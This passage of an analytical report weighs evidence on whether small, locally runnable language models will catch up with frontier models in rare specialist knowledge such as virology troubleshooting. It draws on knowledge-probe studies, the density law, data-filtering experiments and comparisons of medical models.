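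The interval includes zero, but at its upper end, a year of progress would add 4 points, about as much as making the model 1.8 times larger. The data are therefore evidence against rapid catching up on rare facts, but they don't rule out gradual improvement.

### How far the probes can be trusted

The way Li chose the questions favours finding an effect of size. Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered and a stronger one missed, on the grounds that such questions are usually ambiguous. This removed about 15% of the candidates. Some of them, though, may have been sound questions about facts that a small model had learned and a large one had not, which would count against the view. Li also sorted the questions into tiers by the size of model that could answer them and put the same number in each tier, so a fairly steady rise in scores with the logarithm of size is partly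 built into the test.

Leaving the reference models out of the analysis doesn't solve this, because they were still used to select the questions. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, is a better check because Li had no part in designing it. Its scores had an R² of 0.904 against size and rose by only 0.03 points a month at a fixed size. Both figures agree with Li's, but they come from just ten models whose developers had published scores.

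*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is a preprint by a single author, Li, who told Sturb and LawrenceC that AI agents had produced the first version in about four days and that nobody had reviewed it. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. Correcting this lowered R² from 0.917 to 0.815. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. With both problems fixed, the estimated size of GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism and agreed that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models.

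The revised version, which supplies the figures above, no longer deducts points for wrong answers, so scores cannot be negative. It also gives ranges instead of single numbers for the sizes of closed models, but these estimates are still too rough to be much use here, especially because refusals count as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, well below the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 72.6%, but it refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for the earlier model.

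The flat trend over time has held up better than the size estimates. Sturb and LawrenceC recalculated the trend adjusting for developer and model family, without the reference models, and with and without the scoring error. Every result was within 0.4 points a month of zero.

The models in these data also differ in more than size. Larger models usually get more training, and developers choose different training texts and methods. Some models fall far from the line. Nvidia's Nemotron 70B scores like a model of about 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters but scores like a model of 18 billion, perhaps because it refuses so often. Such large gaps are unusual, since Li's method places 86% of models within a factor of three of their true size, but they show that a developer's choices can sometimes matter as much as a severalfold difference in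 parameters.

Most importantly, the hard questions are not about biology. In the three hardest tiers, 43% concern computer scientists, and the rest cover facts such as founding years, river mouths and film directors. Li chose facts that nobody could infer, whereas virology troubleshooting questions may be partly answerable by reasoning. The gap between small and large models could therefore be narrower on VCT than on these probes.

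Li's figure of 15.9 points for each tenfold increase could also differ from one field to another, so it can't simply be carried over to virology. Even within computer science, the models on average recognised 57% of researchers in information retrieval but only 18% of those in computer architecture, although the first group had just seven people. Li suggests that tutorials, blog posts and course materials make some fields more familiar, because recognition depends on how many documents state the particular fact.

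### Room for one field, competition among many

The storage figures make it possible to ask whether a small model could hold a specialist field at all. For a model with 7 billion parameters:

7 billion parameters × 2 bits = 14 billion bits

14 billion bits ÷ 9 bits per fact ≈ 1.6 billion facts

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Under less favourable conditions, a model stores fewer bits, but still a large number.

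| Conditions | Bits per parameter | Facts of 9 bits in 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Figure from Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 2.8 billion |
| 1,000 exposures | 2 | 1.6 billion |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 0.8 billion |
| Compressed to 4 bits after training | 0.7 | 0.5 billion |

At the rate of 67 parameters per fact that Lu and colleagues found for Wikidata, the same model would hold only about 105 million facts.

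Suppose a specialist field consists of 10 million facts that nobody can infer, 100 from each of 100,000 papers. At 9 bits each, the facts total 90 million bits. Storing them would take 45 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or 0.6% of the model. At the Wikidata rate, it would take 670 million, or about 10%. The field's size is made up for this calculation, but even at the Wikidata rate, the field would have to be about ten times larger to fill the model.

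Small models must therefore miss rare facts for some reason other than the size of the field. One reason is that a general model has to use the same parameters to learn several languages, programming, mathematics and a vast amount of common knowledge. When Lu and colleagues trained models to memorise facts and classify text at the same time, the models memorised fewer facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a much larger effect when they mixed useful biographies with junk. Seven-eighths of the training text described so many other invented people that each appeared less than once on average. With 100 exposures to the useful facts, storage of those facts fell by a factor of 20. The models had learned almost nothing about the other people, so the junk had slowed the learning of the useful facts rather than taken up their space. With 1,000 exposures, most of the loss disappeared. Junk made up of a few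 facts repeated many times did no harm.

Like the harmful mixture, a general training dataset contains a huge number of details that each appear only a few times. A small model may therefore fail to learn a rare fact long before it reaches its storage capacity, because the fact appears too rarely among too many others. This makes it somewhat misleading to picture the model as a store that fills up.

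Larger models seem to need less repetition to learn a fact. Li cites Chang and colleagues (2024), who found that models with 7 billion parameters acquired facts significantly more effectively than models with 1 billion. The advantage of size may therefore come partly from learning more each time a fact appears and partly from having more room to store facts.

The view gives good reason to expect that a small general model will miss many of the rare facts that a frontier model recalls, and will keep missing them as long as developers train it on the same broad mixture of text. It does not show that one specialist field is too big for a small model, because the model lacks enough exposure to that field's facts, not the parameters to hold them.

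## The view that small models soon catch up

On most published tests, small models eventually match the score of a much larger model released about a year earlier. Tests of hazardous biology and laboratory troubleshooting are also published sets of written questions. On this view, if a home computer can now run a model that matches last year's frontier score in general science, it should soon be able to run one that matches last year's frontier score in virology.

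Good evidence supports the general pattern. MiniCPM 2.4B, a Chinese model from February 2024, did at least as well as Mistral 7B, which was four months older, with about 35% as many parameters. Li measured a gain on GPQA Diamond that adds up to about 24 points in a year for models of the same size. A small model also has enough capacity to store a specialist field's knowledge. If it lacks rare facts because its training rarely exposes it to them, better training might close the gap.

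### Capability density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, turned this pattern into a measurement. They compare each model with a family of reference models that share one training recipe, and define its capability density as:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ parameters the model has

A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

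Training a reference model at every size would cost too much, so Xiao and colleagues estimated the top number in two steps. They first trained small models with between 5 million and 0.8 billion parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens of text per parameter. For each one they measured the loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the correct answer and the reasoning that leads to it. They then fitted this formula, in which *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants:

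loss = *a* ÷ *N*^α + *b* ÷ *D*^β

Most of these models were too weak to beat random guessing on the tests, so for the second step the researchers used stronger models, with up to tens of billions of parameters, to fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a test score. They could then work backwards from a score through both formulas to estimate how many parameters a reference model would need if it were trained on one trillion tokens.

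Xiao and colleagues applied the method to 29 open-weight models and five tests. MMLU covers broad academic knowledge, BBH covers logic, MATH covers mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP cover programming. Density rose from below 0.1 for the first Llama model, which Meta released in February 2023, to about 3 for Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM3-4B. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density reached by each date:

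ln(highest density) = *A* × days + *B*

They found *A* to be about 0.0073, so the highest density doubles about every 95 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.0073). They call this trend the Densing Law.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in November 2025. It covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. The estimate held up as the researchers added newer models, but the same group used the same approach, so this is not an independent check.

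### How long a tenfold reduction takes

If density doubles every 3.5 months, the number of parameters needed for a given score halves in the same time:

months = 3.5 × log₂(reduction in parameters)

A tenfold reduction takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, doublings. At 3.5 months each, that is 11.6 months. The table shows how long models with 30 billion parameters would take to match larger ones.

| Parameters of the larger model (billions) | Reduction | Doublings | Months |
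|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 times | 1 | 3.5 |
| 300 | 10 times | 3.32 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 33 times | 5.06 | 17.7 |
| 1,600 | 53 times | 5.74 | 20.1 |

These times assume that the larger model had the highest density of any model at its release. Very large models usually don't, because developers lack the computing power and text to train them fully. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was one of the best open-weight models of 2024 but not one of the densest. If a large model has half the highest density at its release, a small model should match it 3.5 months sooner. But the law describes the densest model at each date, so a typical small model will take longer.

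Better hardware shortens the wait only slightly. The computing power of chips at a given price doubles about every 2.1 years, and Xiao and colleagues calculate that the two trends together imply a doubling every 88 days.

### How small models improve

Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise in density to larger and cleaner training datasets. Meta trained the first Llama models on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, that is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with at most 60 for the reference models. Researchers call this over-training, because a larger model trained on less text would reach the same loss with less computing power. Developers accept the extra training cost because a small model is cheaper to run every time someone uses it.

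Over-training can add rare facts, because a model stores a fact better the more often it appears in the training text. If developers collect ten times as much text of the same kind, a fact that appeared 10 times will appear about 100 times. But more web text may contain no further mentions of a finding that only two papers report, and it will add many other facts that compete for the model's capacity. More text also helps a small model only up to a limit, because a larger *D* shrinks only the second term in the loss formula. The first term, which depends on the number of parameters, stays the same.

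Cleaner data can also help with rare facts, since junk text slowed the learning of useful facts in the experiments with invented biographies. The benefit depends on the filter keeping specialist documents. Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text written by a language model. It can repeat a rare fact in many wordings, but the fact has to come from a source document or from that model's memory. Xiao and colleagues warn that synthetic data has also left some models over-optimised for particular benchmarks, which inflates their scores.

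Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities show which other tokens would have been nearly as suitable, so the student can learn more from the same amount of text than it would from the correct tokens alone.

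A student model learns a rare fact from its teacher only if the teacher knows the fact, the fact appears in the teacher's output, and the student has the capacity to store it. General prompts seldom bring up such facts. There is some evidence that such details do pass between models. Models trained independently almost never give the same wrong answer to an obscure question. But Li compared ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, with four models from other developers, and found that when ERNIE and one of the others were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 36% to 50% of the time. Li considers this consistent with heavy training on other models' outputs.

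Distillation has a mixed record on density. Xiao and colleagues studied five small models made from larger ones by distillation or by pruning, which removes the less important parts of a model. Only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its original. The researchers suspect that the other four had too little training. They did not compare the five with equally small models trained without help from a larger one, so their results do not show that distillation is useless.

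Reinforcement learning for reasoning trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out its steps, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This adds few facts, because the model reads no new documents, but it can help the model use what it already knows. In Li's comparison of models with and without a reasoning mode, the gains were largest on questions of medium difficulty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained the most, 17.3 points, so reasoning evidently helps some models recall facts that they miss when they answer quickly.

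The density law does not include these gains, because Xiao and colleagues measured only base models, which have had their main training on text but none of the post-training that follows, such as reinforcement learning. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared base models with the best post-trained models that had used similar amounts of computing power. The base models were far behind on hard mathematics problems but already close to the best post-trained scores on MMLU-Pro, which draws more on knowledge. Reinforcement learning should therefore help small models catch up in reasoning much more than in knowledge.

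### Scores with a maximum

Saturation is another reason to expect small models' scores to catch up, because a frontier model near the maximum score has little room to improve.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this argument. They compare a frontier developer, whose training spending grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget. Better hardware and algorithms keep increasing the useful computing each can afford, though it grows faster for the frontier developer. If a score never falls as computing grows and cannot exceed some maximum, both developers' scores approach the same limit, so the gap between them shrinks to zero.

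The theorem does not predict when this will happen, and it applies to developers with a fixed budget, not to models of a fixed size. As training gets cheaper, such a developer can build larger models, but a model that runs on a home computer is limited to around 30 billion parameters. If a test requires more rare facts than a model of that size can learn, small models' scores could level off well below the maximum.

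Whether the gap closes can also depend on how one measures it. Suppose a small model answers 90% of questions correctly and a frontier model 99%, and some years later they score 99% and 99.99%. The gap has shrunk from 9 points to about 1, but the small model has gone from making 10 times as many errors as the frontier model to making 100 times as many. Fogelson and colleagues show that if error rates keep falling with computing power as current scaling laws suggest, this ratio of error rates grows without limit.

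Some researchers name synthetic biology as a field where the choice of measure could determine whether frontier-level capability spreads widely or stays with a few wealthy developers. If a model only needs to be good enough for a particular task, small models may eventually qualify, however far ahead the frontier is. But if each further improvement makes a model more useful, equal scores on a saturated test are little evidence that a small model has caught up. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) proposes estimating capability from records of how models behave on a saturated test, which only makes sense if models with similar scores can still differ in capability.

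### Does the density law apply to knowledge?

The main objection to the density law is that four of its five tests mostly measure skill in logic, mathematics or programming. Only MMLU is mainly about knowledge, and much of that knowledge is in textbooks. Better training cannot shrink the space such a fact takes up. But as Li notes, it may free up parameters used for reasoning and language, and these could hold more facts, which would allow some slow improvement.

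In Li's results on obscure facts, scores at a fixed size rose only a tenth as fast as the density law predicts. At that rate, density would double about every 35 months, and it would take nine or ten years for a model with a tenth of the parameters to match a larger one. At the upper end of Li's confidence interval, it would still take almost four years. The lower end is below zero, which would mean that small models were not catching up at all.

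Broad academic knowledge falls somewhere between obscure facts and mathematics. Zhang, Jin and colleagues used results from thousands of open-weight models to estimate the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given size and date. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimates at the start and end of their data, which run from 2022 to 2026, were:

| Test | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
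| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics problems) | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad academic questions) | 15% | 52% |

The best small models have improved greatly on both tests, but on MMLU-Pro they still score far below the maximum, and larger models keep a clear lead.

The improvement on MMLU-Pro seems to have come mainly from longer training. Among models released up to March 2025, the best score for a given amount of training computation hardly changed. Training computation is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 1.1 × 10²³ operations with 1.4 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁴ with 15 trillion. Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimate that the best models trained with 10²⁴ operations reach about 56% on MMLU-Pro, close to the 52% in the table. If longer training is the main cause, progress will become harder to sustain, because another tenfold increase would take 150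 trillion tokens and Tsinghua University acknowledges that the supply of public text can barely keep pace with demand.

Another criticism is that better algorithms may help small models less than large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much more computation the models then needed. At small scales, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain, even after including improvements they had not tested themselves. Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help more as training runs get larger. Replacing an older network design with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9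 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a higher one.

The finding is a bigger problem for developers with small training budgets than for small models. The transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters and took very little computation to train. A 13-billion-parameter model is small, but training it on 15 trillion tokens takes as much computation as training some much larger models, so it can benefit from methods that work best with large amounts of training computation.

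Researchers also disagree about how widely the finding applies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as settled that progress so far has favoured large training runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimate that better algorithms help equally at every scale, and says there is too little data to test this assumption.

Gundlach and colleagues also point out that when gains depend on scale, progress can look exponential compared with one reference model and absent compared with another. This applies directly to the density law, and Xiao and colleagues accept that its growth rate depends on the choice of reference models and tests. The doubling time of 3.5 months is therefore a reasonable summary of progress on the tests they used, but there is no good reason to apply it to specialist facts.

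### Troubleshooting as a skill

Someone who expects small models to catch up can accept all this and still expect them to do well on virology tests, because troubleshooting is partly a skill. Working out why an experiment failed means ruling out explanations that don't fit the results. If a sample that should have been blank gives a signal, contamination is a likely cause in almost any laboratory. A model can learn this kind of reasoning from many fields and apply it to virology without having read about the exact problem.

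The design of VCT gives this reply some support. Ho and Berg note that its writers meant to write questions that nobody could find on the internet. If they succeeded, a frontier model can't simply remember the answers either and must work many of them out from related knowledge, though that knowledge may itself be rare. Models also still had room to improve on VCT when they had largely saturated WMDP and LAB-Bench, which suggests that VCT requires something the other two don't.

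Suppose a test has 100 questions, of which 60 require only general skill and 40 also require a rare fact each. A small model with the skill and a tenth of the rare facts would score 64%, while an equally skilled frontier model with half of the facts would score 80%. Small models might reach 60% about as quickly as the density law predicts, and then take many years to get from 64% to 80%.

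## The view that training data and documents matter more than size

The third view is that a model's knowledge depends mainly on its training text and any documents it can access. This would make parameter count a poor guide to hazardous knowledge, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in their knowledge of a field if their developers trained them on different documents.

Small models seem to miss rare facts largely because those facts seldom appear in general training text, which developers choose. If developers' choices matter most, small models have no fixed lag behind frontier models in specialist biology. A small model whose developer concentrated on the field could catch up years before a much larger one whose developer left it out.

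### Same size, different documents

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that changed the training documents and held model size constant. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the same design and 550 billion tokens of training. They trained one model on the whole collection of documents and the others on versions from which they had first removed documents likely to contain dual-use biology. The paper passed peer review and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

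The stronger filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. This removed about 8% of the main web collection and 9% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. The weaker filter worked the same way on the main collection, but a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the smaller set and kept many of them, so only 5% of that set was removed. The filtered models were trained twice on a little of the remaining text to keep the total amount of training equal.

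O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, but found that a model can get many of its questions right without that knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, and three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when shown only the options. The researchers therefore added two stricter versions, on which guessing also scores 25%. One leaves out those 405 questions. In the other, they compare the probability the model gives each option separately, without showing it the options together.

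| Test | No filter | Stronger filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP-Bio, without the 405 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP-Bio, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (broad academic knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The stronger filter lowered the model's score on the full test by 12.9 points, almost half of its margin over guessing. When the model could not compare the options, it did no better than chance. Its average on the general tests fell by only half a point, so a general loss of ability does not explain the drop.

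The researchers checked whether the filtered models scored lower because they had seen fewer multiple-choice biology questions. They gave the unfiltered model and the one with the weaker filter extra practice on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both gained about 2 points on the version of the test without the 405 questions, and the gap of about 10 points between them remained. The filtered models were also much harder to retrain in the missing subject than models with safeguards added after training.

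Because the models had the same size, design and amount of training, the differences in their biology scores must come almost entirely from the choice of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for biology because scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of the training text. Filtering seems to work less well against toxic language, which a model can produce without specialist knowledge.

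The experiment shows that a model needs the documents, but not that they are enough. Removing text made a small model worse, but the study did not test whether adding text could bring a small model up to the frontier. All the models were also the same size, so the results cannot show whether a tenfold change in size would have mattered more than the filter.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested other developers' small models and found that scores varied widely at similar sizes. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.4% on the full WMDP-Bio test and OLMo-2 7B scored 67.3%, while the researchers' own unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 52.8%. They attribute the gap to the other two models' better tuning and far larger amount of training text. Google's much smaller Gemma 3 4B also beat their model, scoring 61.0%, but the two tied at about 36% when the models could not compare the answer options. Some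 of Gemma's advantage may therefore come from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology.

### Size cannot replace missing documents

A larger model might make up for missing documents by learning more from the few that a filter misses. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how filtering works at different sizes by training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, while keeping biology. One filter removed whole documents, as in *Deep Ignorance*, and the other removed only the medical words and passages from each document.

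Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford calculated that an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest filtered models with about 1/30 of the computing power when the filter removed whole documents, and less than 1/7,000 when it removed individual passages. After passages were removed, the 1.8-billion-parameter model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

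These figures allow a rough comparison between documents and size. The researchers increased model size and training text together, so computing power grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters:

equivalent reduction in size = √(reduction in computing power)

Removing whole documents was therefore equivalent to making the model about 5.5 (√30) times smaller. On medical text, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model performed like an unfiltered one with about 330 million parameters. The passage filter was equivalent to making the model about 84 times smaller, with roughly 21 million parameters. This estimate is probably an extrapolation, because every model trained in the study was larger than that.

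The largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and the trend may not continue to frontier sizes. If it does, OpenAI's filtering of hazardous biology from the training data of both gpt-oss models would have lowered gpt-oss-120b's biology scores more than gpt-oss-20b's. The gap between their scores would then understate the effect of size in unfiltered models.

### Adding specialist data to a frontier model

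The opposite experiment is to give a model extra training in one field. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, its general flagship model at the time, by training it further on life-science data. It offers the resulting model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, only to approved organisations. OpenAI publishes neither model's size, but such training does not normally change the number of parameters.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Difference in points |
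|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 44.1% | 53.3% | +9.2 |
| Labwork Bench (results of laboratory procedures) | 55.8% | 63.2% | +7.4 |
| LifeSciBench (applied research tasks) | 58.8% | 63.4% | +4.6 |
| Biorisk knowledge (unpublished multiple-choice questions) | 78.3% | 81.1% | +2.8 |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 37.3% | 36.4% | −0.9 |
| Virology troubleshooting (SecureBio questions) | 53.7% | 51.2% | −2.5 |

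OpenAI states that the new model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every biological and chemical risk evaluation except virology troubleshooting. In OpenAI's published results, the model also scored slightly lower on ProtocolQA, by about one question out of 108, and on a DNA design task (13.6% against 13.8%). These differences are small enough that calling these scores a match is reasonable.

OpenAI notes that it did not specifically train the model on virology. This fits the view well, because scores rose most on the practical laboratory work that the extra training was meant to improve and did not rise on virology. Specialist training also helped more than extra computing power on TroubleshootingBench, where GPT-Rosalind-5.5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 49.6% although it uses roughly ten times as much computing power to answer.

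The virology gap is small, about eight questions if the test is as long as VCT, so it is better evidence that virology performance did not improve than that it got worse. OpenAI also trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, so some of its gains could come from answering questions that GPT-5.5 declined. Refusals may not explain much, since SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 hardly ever refused on HPCT, but OpenAI gives no refusal rates for this comparison.

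The comparison also provides little evidence about whether specialist data could make up for a large difference in size, because GPT-5.5 was already a frontier model and the extra training changed its score by less than 10 points on each of these tests.

### Small medical models

Ordinary medicine is a better test of that question because developers have built small medical models and compared them with much larger general ones. Many of these comparisons use MedQA, a set of four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

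Early evidence for the value of specialist data comes from *BioMedLM* (2024), which describes a model with 2.7 billion parameters trained on biomedical text. After further training for the exam, it scored 50.3%, or 54.7% with additional practice questions. GPT-Neo, a general model of the same size, scored 37.7% after similar exam training. BioMedLM's best score was also slightly above the 53.6% of GPT-3.5, which the paper lists at 175 billion parameters, about 65 times as many. But BioMedLM had trained on thousands of example questions, while GPT-3.5 had seen only a few.

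The results for Google's newer MedGemma models are less favourable. These models are medical versions of the general Gemma 3 models, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares them with a small general model, Qwen3 VL 4B, and with Google's much more capable Gemini models.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Type | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 | general | 37.7% |
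| BioMedLM | 2.7 | medical | 54.7% |
| MedGemma 1 4B | 4 | medical | 64.4% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 4 | medical | 69.1% |
| Qwen3 VL 4B | 4 | general | 76.8% |
| MedGemma 1 27B | 27 | medical | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | undisclosed | general | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | general | 95.1% |

The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma, which fits on a home computer, scores above the 81.4% that *BioMedLM* lists for GPT-4, although the two tests used different set-ups. It scores about 10 points below Gemini 3 Pro. Both original MedGemma models trained on the same medical questions, but the larger one scored 21 points higher, so specialist training did not remove the advantage of size.

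At 4 billion parameters, the general Qwen model scores almost 8 points higher than the newer medical one. A medical label is therefore a poor guide to how much medicine a model knows. This result counts against the expectation that specialist models do better, but it doesn't contradict the broader claim about data. Qwen's developers may have used more medical text, more exam questions or better training methods, all of which are factors other than size.

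The MedGemma models are also an imperfect test of how much training on medical documents helps. According to *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google added no further collection of medical text in the main training stage, because Gemma 3 had already been trained on a large general mixture. The new text consisted of practice questions with answers from a larger model, including about 9,000 questions from MedQA's training set and 200,000 that the larger model generated. This kind of training may improve exam technique as much as knowledge.

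MedQA covers material that every medical student learns and many textbooks repeat, so success on it is weak evidence that a small model could learn facts that appear in only a few papers.

### Weighing frequency against size

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) compared the two influences directly by varying both how common a subject was and how large the model was. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated system checked each reference against publication databases, and another language model judged whether it was relevant. Each answer received a quality score between 0 and 1, with the highest scores going to real, relevant references with correct details.

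Smith and colleagues based their main analysis on 16 dense models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 × log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of published works on the topic, and σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*) is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The number of works stands in for how often the topic appears in the training text, which developers do not disclose. The formula gives these predictions:

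| Parameters | 100 works on the topic | 10,000 works | 1 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

A 70-billion-parameter model should do better on a very common topic than a 405-billion-parameter model does on a rare one, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to how well a model will do on a particular subject.

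The fitted numbers also show how many extra parameters make up for a rarer topic. If a topic has a tenth as many published works, the sum inside the formula falls by 0.46. To restore it, log₁₀ *P* has to rise by 0.46 ÷ 1.48, or 0.31, which means multiplying the parameters by 10^0.31, or about 2.0. Straight-line fits give a similar answer. Quality rises by about 0.22 for each tenfold increase in size among the Llama models, and by 0.08 for each tenfold increase in published works across all 16 models:

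increase in parameters = 10^(0.080 ÷ 0.224) ≈ 2.3

A topic that is ten times rarer therefore needs a model a little more than twice as large. The experiments with invented biographies are consistent with this, since models stored about twice as much per parameter when each fact appeared ten times as often.

A model with a tenth of the parameters would need a topic with about 600 times as many published works to make up the difference, according to the straight-line figures, or about 1,650 times as many according to the S-shaped curve. On this evidence, size matters a great deal, and more text of the usual kind is a weak substitute for it.

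But as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, a new paper mostly adds new facts and only sometimes repeats old ones. A training collection that repeated the same facts more often could help a small model more than one would expect from their figures. They could not test this because they studied finished models and could not change the training text.

Size alone accounts for 42% of the variation in quality scores, and topic frequency adds another 18%. Much of the remaining 40% may come from differences between developers. Models with the same number of parameters differed by up to 0.23 in quality, about as much as a tenfold increase in size adds. Llama models did consistently better than expected for their size, while Gemma and Qwen models did worse. These differences are some of the best evidence for the view that training data and documents matter more than size, although training methods could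 explain them equally well.

When the researchers averaged each model's scores across topics, size alone accounted for 79% of the variation between models. Larger models also recalled more obscure work. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Few specialist virology papers are cited thousands of times, so a small general model will probably miss most of that literature.

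Even very large models do poorly on rare topics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. For such topics, they recommend giving models documents to consult instead.

The formula describes scholarly references, and other kinds of knowledge may follow a different pattern. One of the five authors co-founded the company that makes the checking system. The other four compared the system's results with human judgements and found 94% agreement, and it never classified an invented reference as real.

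### Reading instead of remembering

In retrieval, a search program looks for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the question before the model answers. The facts then come from the passages, so the model doesn't need to store them in its parameters.

Retrieving documents should help most with rare facts, because a model already remembers common ones. Mallen and colleagues, cited by Smith and colleagues, found that models' own memory was reliable only for well-known subjects and that models needed retrieval for the rest. Kandpal and colleagues similarly found that human raters who had the relevant article did no worse on obscure questions.

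To test retrieval in dual-use biology, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their own models with and without the relevant abstract. The models trained on filtered data did well when given the abstract, so a model with 6.9 billion parameters can use specialist facts that its developers kept out of its training.

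A simple calculation shows how far this could narrow the gap between small and large models. Suppose search finds the right passage for a share *r* of questions, and both models answer equally well when they have it. They then differ only on the remaining questions, where they rely on memory:

gap with retrieval = (1 − *r*) × gap without retrieval

If a frontier model remembers 50% of the answers and a small model 10%, the gap without retrieval is 40 points. If search finds the right passage 80% of the time, the gap shrinks to 8 points, but at 30% it shrinks only to 28. If the frontier model is better at searching or at understanding what it reads, the gap will shrink less.

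The test by O'Brien and colleagues corresponds to an *r* of 100%, because each question came with the abstract that contained its answer. They also asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract. The result shows that small models can read a short, relevant passage, which is the easiest part of using the scientific literature.

### What documents cannot supply

Finding the right source often takes knowledge of the field. Someone with a failed experiment may not know which possible causes to look up, or what specialists call the problem. Experts taking VCT could consult almost anything and still got most questions wrong, which suggests access to documents solves only part of the difficulty of finding the right source. In half an hour, a model can read far more than a person, but its results still depend on what it searches for.

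O'Brien and colleagues add that if hazardous information is easy to find, a person could search for it without a language model. Retrieval might then greatly raise a small model's test score while adding less to what its user could already do. The model would still help someone who could find the papers but not understand them.

Papers can also disagree about whether a method works, perhaps because the laboratories used different materials or because one of them made a mistake. Choosing between the papers takes background knowledge about which methods are reliable and which details matter, and no single passage is likely to contain all of it. A frontier model that has learned more of the field should be better at this. Tests that supply one correct passage for each question cannot measure this ability.

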